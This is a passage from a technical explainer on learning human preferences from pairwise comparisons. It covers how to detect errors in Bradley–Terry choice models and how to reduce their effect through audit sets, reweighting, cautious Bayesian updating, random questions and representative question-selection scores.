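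The three reward models in Oh and colleagues' study also score each answer separately. GPT-5 compares the answers directly, so it could be inconsistent, but its inconsistencies may not resemble people's. The Bradley–Terry model can still mispredict how often these judges pick the better-scoring answer, and the trained models can still fail to represent the judges' scores. But the experiments can't show how well active selection works with annotators who want different things or answer carelessly.

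The large-gap rules might do well with careless annotators, since a label is more likely to be right when one answer is much better. They could do worse when people disagree about what makes an answer good. If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, a rule that looks for large gaps in average utility may rarely select pairs that differ mainly in length. The data would then show little of the disagreement.

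Few studies use human labels, and their results are mixed. Zhao and Jun found a benefit with HH-RLHF, where the learner selected from choices people had already made. Zhou and Biyik found no benefit with their crowd-sourced judgments about robots, and left learning from several annotators to future work.

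## How can choice model errors be detected and their effect reduced?

Researchers can detect many errors in a choice model by checking whether people's answers to different questions fit together as the model predicts. This doesn't require knowing anyone's true utilities, but it does require suitable questions, which many datasets lack. After finding an error, researchers may be able to get better utility estimates from an existing dataset by reweighting the answers, learning from them more cautiously or fitting a richer choice model. If they can still ask people questions, they can also change what they ask.

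### Checking whether log-odds add up

Three options are enough to test the Bradley–Terry model. Under the model, the log-odds of a choice, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the utility gap, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. In the earlier example with circular preferences, people pick A over B and B over C 60% of the time each, so the model predicts that they pick A over C 69% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

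A discrepancy of this size could easily be due to chance with 20 answers about each pair, but with 100 it would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies.

A hundred options form 161,700 triples, too many to check one at a time. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, combine the evidence from all pairs. For the Bradley–Terry model, their statistic is

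Σ n(i,j) × (observed share − predicted share)²

where n(i,j) is the number of times people compared options i and j. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons with circular preferences and shares of 45/45/10, the statistic is 6.2. A correct model would give about 0.25 on average.

Singh and Davidov worked out most of the theory for comparisons with a numerical result, such as the points margin in a basketball game. They report that the Bradley–Terry version worked in early experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory because it doesn't account for each answer being either a win or a loss.

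In one simulation with numerical results, they compared each pair of 30 options ten times, with circular preferences among just four of the options. Their test detected the circularity 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the traditional method, which counts circular triples. They also tested nine seasons of results from the NBA, the North American basketball league, and found that the margins failed to add up in every season. But the teams involved in circular results kept changing. A team involved one season had a 51% chance of being involved the next, compared with 39% for other teams, so dropping those teams would not have fixed the model for long.

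The test cannot detect a misfit when the compared pairs form a chain or a tree, because the statistic is then always zero. This happened with the three researchers who each left out one pair in the circular example. Uneven data can also hide a misfit. When Singh and Davidov concentrated the comparisons on a few pairs and put the circular preferences there, a test on all pairs detected them 11% of the time, while a test restricted to pairs with at least ten comparisons detected them 68% of the time.

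*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) analyses another formal test of whether a dataset fits the model. But any test that relies on loops is hard to apply to text, because most answers appear in only one comparison. A researcher can instead check whether predicted win rates match actual ones within groups of pairs. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer an 80% chance of winning in a large set of pairs, and that answer wins 80% of the time. If it wins 90% of the pairs about kettles and 70% of the pairs about tax returns, the prediction is too low for kettles and too high for tax returns, even though it is correct on average.

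### Asking the same question again

Repeated questions can show whether people waver or disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B. If they all have the same utility gap, each person has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, and gives the same answer twice

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time. If 90% of people repeat their answer, their tastes must differ, and a model with one utility per answer leaves this out.

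Repeating questions also lets a researcher bound how much of a model's error is due to noise. If someone gives the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time, a perfect model would predict between 82% and 90% of their choices, depending on how the noise is spread across questions. A fitted model that predicts only 67% must have some other problem, such as a wrong choice rule, a missing feature or too little data.

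This assumes the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, and people who change their minds between the two questions will look less consistent.

A researcher can also repeat a pair under different conditions. Adding a third option to the menu tests whether the ratio of the first two options' choice probabilities stays the same. Asking about the pair after a different series of questions tests whether earlier questions affect the choice.

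### Comparing fits from different pairs

If the choice model is correct and the pairs link all the options, the mix of pairs affects the fitted utilities only by chance. A researcher can therefore test the model by fitting it to different kinds of pairs and checking whether the utilities differ by more than chance would explain.

Errors in the choice model can be detected by splitting the dataset into pairs with small utility gaps and pairs with large ones. A random split doesn't work, because both halves have the same mix of pairs and a wrong model gives the same wrong utilities in each. For the careless person who flips a coin on one answer in ten, estimating a large gap by adding up eight small ones gives 3.59, while asking about it directly gives 2.65. The mismatch shows that the model is wrong, and the lower direct estimate suggests careless answers.

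The researcher has to sort the pairs by something other than the answers used to fit the model, because sorting them by how one-sided those answers were would make the two fits differ even if the model were right.

Two further problems can produce false alarms. A neural network trained only on answers about kettles may predict choices about tax returns badly because its training data included none, even if its choice rule is correct. In data from an active learner, each subset may leave out answers that influenced later questions, and Danaf and colleagues' simulations showed that this can shift the estimates even when the choice model is correct.

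### Keeping a random audit set

An audit set is a random sample of questions from the target distribution that the researcher keeps out of the fit. It measures how well the model predicts choices in that distribution, whatever the cause of its errors. Holding out part of an existing dataset doesn't do this, because the held-out part has the same unrepresentative mix of questions as the rest.

A researcher can measure an agreement rate of 70% to within about 6 percentage points with 200 pairs, or about 3 points with 800. Eight hundred pairs is a small number next to a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, but not for someone who can ask each person only twenty questions. That researcher could ask 100 people two audit questions each, which would measure the model's average performance but not show which people it gets wrong.

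Audit sets are better for comparing two models than for measuring one, because both models are tested on the same pairs. Suppose two models make different predictions for 40 of the 200 pairs, and one of them predicts 28 of those correctly. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

An audit doesn't directly test the utilities, since a model can predict clicks well but wrongly estimate how strongly people feel. The audit also goes out of date when training changes which answers an assistant writes, so the researcher needs a new sample.

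### Finding questions that separate rival models

An active learner can ask questions that would reveal errors in its choice model, but it may never ask them if it selects questions by ordinary expected information gain. In the simulated gambles described earlier, a learner that assumed expected utility theory would never have asked about a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $10. Yet about 50 answers to that question would usually be enough to show that someone who feels losses more strongly than gains doesn't fit the theory.

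To find such questions, the learner can treat the choice model as uncertain. It assigns a probability to each rival model, then uses the same formula as for utilities to calculate how much information an answer should give about which model is right.

Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, and the learner considers two models equally likely. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will pick A over C 69% of the time, and a model with circular preferences predicts 40%. Asking people to choose between A and C would therefore give the learner an average of 0.06 bits of information about which model is right. Asking about A and B again would give it none, because both models predict 60%.

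A static dataset without any A–C comparisons can't show which choice model is right, however many answers it contains. An active learner can ask for those comparisons, but it also needs a good list of candidate models. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, note that many methods for handling a wrong model assume that the true model is in a known set. If it isn't, the learner can only find the least bad candidate.

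### Reweighting answers already collected

Reweighting makes an existing dataset count as if it had the target mix of questions. Each answer's contribution to the loss gets the weight

share of this kind of question in the target / share in the data

In the circular example with shares of 45/45/10 and a target that treats the three pairs equally, the weights are 0.74 for A–B and B–C and 3.33 for A–C. The fit then gives all three options the same utility. This is the best the model can do for that target, but the misspecification error remains.

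Tang, Sloman and Kaski note that reweighting has proved effective against differences between the questions used for fitting and those that matter later. The price is precision, because a few answers carry much of the weight. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 answers in the 45/45/10 dataset, this gives about 620. If A–C comparisons made up only 1% of the data, their weight would be 33 and the result would be about 87. If there were no A–C comparisons, weighting could not correct for their absence. Researchers can cap the largest weights, but this removes part of the correction.

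In practice, researchers can't count how often each possible pair of texts will matter, so they have to reweight broad groups, such as topics. If 90% of a dataset concerns computer code but users ask about code only half the time, reweighting by topic makes 10,000 answers about as informative as 3,600 unweighted ones. It also doesn't correct any mismatch within a topic.

An active learner that always asks the highest-scoring question has no chance of asking any other at that moment, so there is no selection probability to divide by. The researcher can use the proportions of broad groups instead, or design the learner to choose at random, with known probabilities, among good questions.

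Reweighting is also meant to make predictions accurate, rather than the estimated utilities. For the careless person, giving more weight to questions with large gaps would improve predictions of similar choices but move the estimated utilities further from the truth.

### Learning less from each answer

A learner that distrusts its choice model can draw weaker conclusions from each answer. In Sloman and colleagues' simulations, assuming more noise than there was reduced active learning bias. Generalised Bayesian updating extends this idea by replacing Bayes' rule with

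new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−ω × loss)

The loss measures how badly a set of utilities fits the answer, and ω controls how strongly the answer changes the learner's beliefs. If the loss is minus the log of the predicted probability and ω is 1, this is the ordinary rule. In the earlier example with a utility gap of either +1 or −1, one click on A raised the probability of +1 from 50% to 73%. The same click raises it to only 65% with ω = 0.6, and to 55% with ω = 0.2.

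Lowering ω has a different effect from lowering the rationality parameter β. A learner that halves β will eventually estimate utility gaps twice as large to match the same choices. Halving ω makes the learner count two answers as one, so its estimates settle more slowly but at the same values as before. On a large fixed dataset, lowering ω therefore leaves the best-fitting utilities almost unchanged, and it helps mainly when answers are scarce.

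Barlas and colleagues also tested a loss that discounts surprising answers. The discount depends on

1 / √(1 + (distance from the expected answer / c)²)

where a smaller c makes the learner more suspicious. This loss requires answers on a continuous scale, because it uses the rate at which the log-probability changes as the answer changes. It doesn't work for simple clicks, which leaves the version that only lowers ω.

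Barlas and colleagues used the same generalised update to choose questions. They scored each question by how far its possible answers would shift the learner's beliefs on average, giving less weight to answers that are suspect under the loss.

One of their four simulated tasks concerned preferences. A simulated person compared two baskets of three goods and answered on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. The learner asked ten questions, using the loss based on log-probabilities with ω = 0.6. In one test, 40% of the answers were too low. In another, the noise was 4 or 10 times as large as the learner assumed. The table shows the root-mean-square prediction error over 50 runs:

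| Questions and update | Correct model | Contaminated answers | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary active questions, ordinary update | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Ordinary active questions, generalised update | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Generalised active questions, generalised update | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random questions, generalised update | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

When answers were contaminated, changing only the update made little difference. The error fell clearly when the learner also stopped choosing questions by ordinary expected information gain. Random questions then did about as well as the new selection rule. When the noise level was wrong, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

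In a separate regression task, Barlas and colleagues applied several updates to the same fixed data, 30% of which were contaminated. Their preferred loss reduced their main measure of prediction error from 0.55 to 0.50. Another version too quickly treated good data as outliers and raised the error to 1.02. Researchers therefore need to choose ω and c well, but Barlas and colleagues point out that few methods exist for choosing ω before any data arrive.

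These tests involved only outliers or the wrong noise, so they don't show whether cautious updating would help when the model has the wrong form, such as when it leaves out a feature.

### Fitting a richer choice model

A richer choice model can remove the misfit itself. The drawback is that more combinations of its parameters may explain the same choices.

Suppose a researcher adds a rate of careless answers to the Bradley–Terry model. A learner that asks only about near-ties can't estimate this rate, because carelessness and slightly smaller utility gaps lead to almost the same answers. When the true gap is 0.5, someone who flips a coin on one answer in ten picks the better option 61.0% of the time, and a careful person whose gaps are 10% smaller picks it 61.1% of the time. When the true gap is 4, the figures are 93% and 97%, and a couple of hundred answers are usually enough to tell the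 two people apart.

Giving each person their own β works if everyone has the same utilities, because differences in how consistently people choose can then be attributed to β. If utilities may differ too, the researcher again can't tell strong preferences from careful answering. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because it only measures the same choice probabilities more precisely. The researcher needs information from outside the choices or an assumption about how people's utilities compare.

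A mixture model divides people into groups with different utilities. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that one anonymous pairwise choice per person isn't enough, in general, to identify the groups. A dataset is more useful for identifying them if it includes many answers from each person and records who gave each answer. A few prolific workers produced most of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues checked, so if the data identified those workers, utilities could be fitted separately for each of them.

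To represent circular preferences, a researcher can add a part to the model that utilities can't explain. Singh and Davidov describe a way to split comparison results into a utility part and a circular part. For the person who picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 60%, splitting the log-odds gives a utility gap of 0.47 at each step and a circular part of 0.53 that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Adding the two parts reproduces all three percentages. This person's overall order is still A, B, C, so a circular part doesn't necessarily mean that preferences run in a circle.

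With 100 options, the utilities require 99 parameters and the circular part requires 4,851. The total equals the number of pairs, so the model can fit any set of pairwise probabilities but can't predict a pair that nobody has compared. Researchers can reduce the number of parameters by assuming that only a few triples are circular. If an assistant's training requires one score per answer, they still have to decide what to do with the circular part. Dropping it brings back the original problem, because the remaining utilities depend on how much weight the split gave each pair.

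Developers who control the data can instead make the simple model fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if preferred answers come from one source and rejected answers come independently from another. An answer's utility is then

log(probability from the good source / probability from the bad source)

Suppose the good source writes the vinegar recipe 40% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, while both write the long explanation 20% of the time. The recipe's utility is log 4, or 1.39, and the explanation's is 0. With these utilities, the recipe should be the preferred answer in 80% of the pairs that contain both, which is the share these frequencies produce. DeltaQwen, which always labels the larger model's answer as better, comes close to this design. But utilities learned this way describe the difference between two sources of text, and they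 match what people value only if people prefer one source's answers for the same reasons.

### Mixing in random questions

An active learner can reduce the effect of choice model errors by drawing some questions at random from the target distribution. If a fifth of its questions are drawn this way, no kind of question can be more than five times as common in the target as in the data. The ratio C in Amortila and colleagues' bound is then at most 5, whatever the other questions are. If half are drawn this way, C is at most 2.

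The protection can be weak at first. In the earlier example, ratings rose and then fell with an answer's length, while the learner assumed a straight line and asked only about the shortest and longest answers. Adding random questions would change its error as follows:

| Share of random questions | Root-mean-square error in rating points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 |
| 20% | 6.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| 100% | 3.0 |

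If a fifth of the questions are chosen at random, the active questions that make up the other four-fifths still dominate the fit. With unlimited answers, reweighting would reduce the error to 3.0, but mostly by giving the active questions very little weight.

The random questions can also reveal errors in the model. Medium-length answers would get ratings near 10 where the learner predicts about 1, so a researcher would soon see that a straight line is wrong. The researcher can reserve some of these questions as an audit set, but the audit is no longer unbiased once the learner has fitted its model to their ratings.

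Including random questions slows learning when the choice model is right. In the example about how long an answer can get before someone prefers a summary, 100 questions near the limit were as informative as about 1,000 random ones. Making half of the questions random would lose almost half of that advantage.

### Scoring questions for more than information

Instead of adding random questions, a learner can change how it scores them. Tang, Sloman and Kaski propose a score called R-I, for "representative and informative":

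R-I(q) = information gain of q × [1 − λ × D(questions so far and q) / D(questions so far)]

D measures how far a set of questions is from the target distribution. It is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar the questions are to each other with how similar they are to questions from the target. D is zero when the two distributions match. The number λ sets the importance of representativeness.

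Suppose one question has an expected information gain of 0.30 bits but would increase D by 10%. Another has a gain of 0.20 bits and would reduce D by 20%. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.135 and 0.120, so the learner asks the more informative question. With λ = 0.75, they are 0.053 and 0.080, so it asks the more representative one.

A second score, R-IDeA, also tries to find questions whose answers will move the learner towards the truth as well as towards the best fit. ("DeA" stands for "de-amplifying".) The learner trains a second model g, which has to fit the answers so far while differing from the learner's own predictions by at least τ. The score is

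R-IDeA(q) = R-I(q) × σ((|learner's prediction − g's prediction| − τ) / κ)

where σ is the logistic function and κ controls how sharply the score rises around τ. The learner therefore favours questions on which the two models disagree strongly. The second model stands in for the best-fitting one, which the learner doesn't know.

The theoretical case for this step has a gap. Tang, Sloman and Kaski present a proof that if the learner's prediction is far enough from the best fit, the best fit must lie between that prediction and the truth. But the prediction could be far from the best fit in either direction. If the truth is 60% and the best fit is 65%, the conclusion holds for a learner that predicts 80% but not for one that predicts 40%. Moving the second learner's prediction to 65% still reduces its error from 20 points to 5, so large disagreements can be worth resolving even though the theorem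 doesn't hold as stated.

They tested both scores on three simulated tasks: fitting a line to a curve, locating two sources of a signal, and choosing when to take blood samples after giving a drug. None of the tasks involved preferences. In the main results, R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error on all three tasks, and R-I did better than ordinary expected information gain.

The extra results are less favourable. When Tang, Sloman and Kaski made the curve harder to approximate and set λ to 0.25, both scores did worse than random questions. On the signal task, R-IDeA also did worse than random questions when λ was 1. The researchers have no general method for choosing λ and τ, and a setting that works on one task can fail on another.

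Outliers can also make R-IDeA less accurate than ordinary expected information gain. When Barlas and colleagues contaminated 30% of the answers in their regression task, R-IDeA had an error of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for expected information gain. A learner also needs a sample from the target distribution to calculate either score, so neither helps if the researcher doesn't know which questions will matter.

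### Asking about what earlier data left open

A learner may already have data that are reliable about some features and misleading about others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem in robots. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and carefully keeps it away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it passes to a person. An ordinary learner might conclude that the person's safety doesn't matter, then use its first questions to correct that mistake.

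Their method sorts the features into three groups before asking anything. It checks how consistently the demonstrations handled each feature, and a language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then changes its beliefs about the weights:

- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps what it learned.
- For features that they left open, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
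- For irrelevant features, it assumes weights close to zero.

Expected information gain now favours questions about the open features, because that is where most of the uncertainty lies. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on. The choice model allows for this by giving each feature an attention weight β:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ β × weight × difference between A and B on the feature)

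If the robot asks the person to consider only the distance to other people, it sets β to zero for everything else. Like most remedies, this one tries to make the model match how people answer, but it also tries to get them to answer as the model assumes.

In simulations of two tasks, the revised starting beliefs improved the reward of the robot's chosen movements by 13.0% over a standard active learner after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Explanations helped early on, but performance later declined when only one feature was open. The robot had learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others.

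Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. The revised beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and using both improved it by more than the two separate gains added together. People also found questions with explanations easier to answer, although one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the sorting is wrong. In the simulations, labelling a well-taught feature as open made the robot discard good information.

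A similar approach could help with a preference dataset in which correct answers are nearly always long. The existing comparisons can't separate the value of length from that of correctness, but a few new comparisons between short correct answers and long incorrect answers could do so. The developer would have to know that correctness might matter, because the method can only test features on its list.
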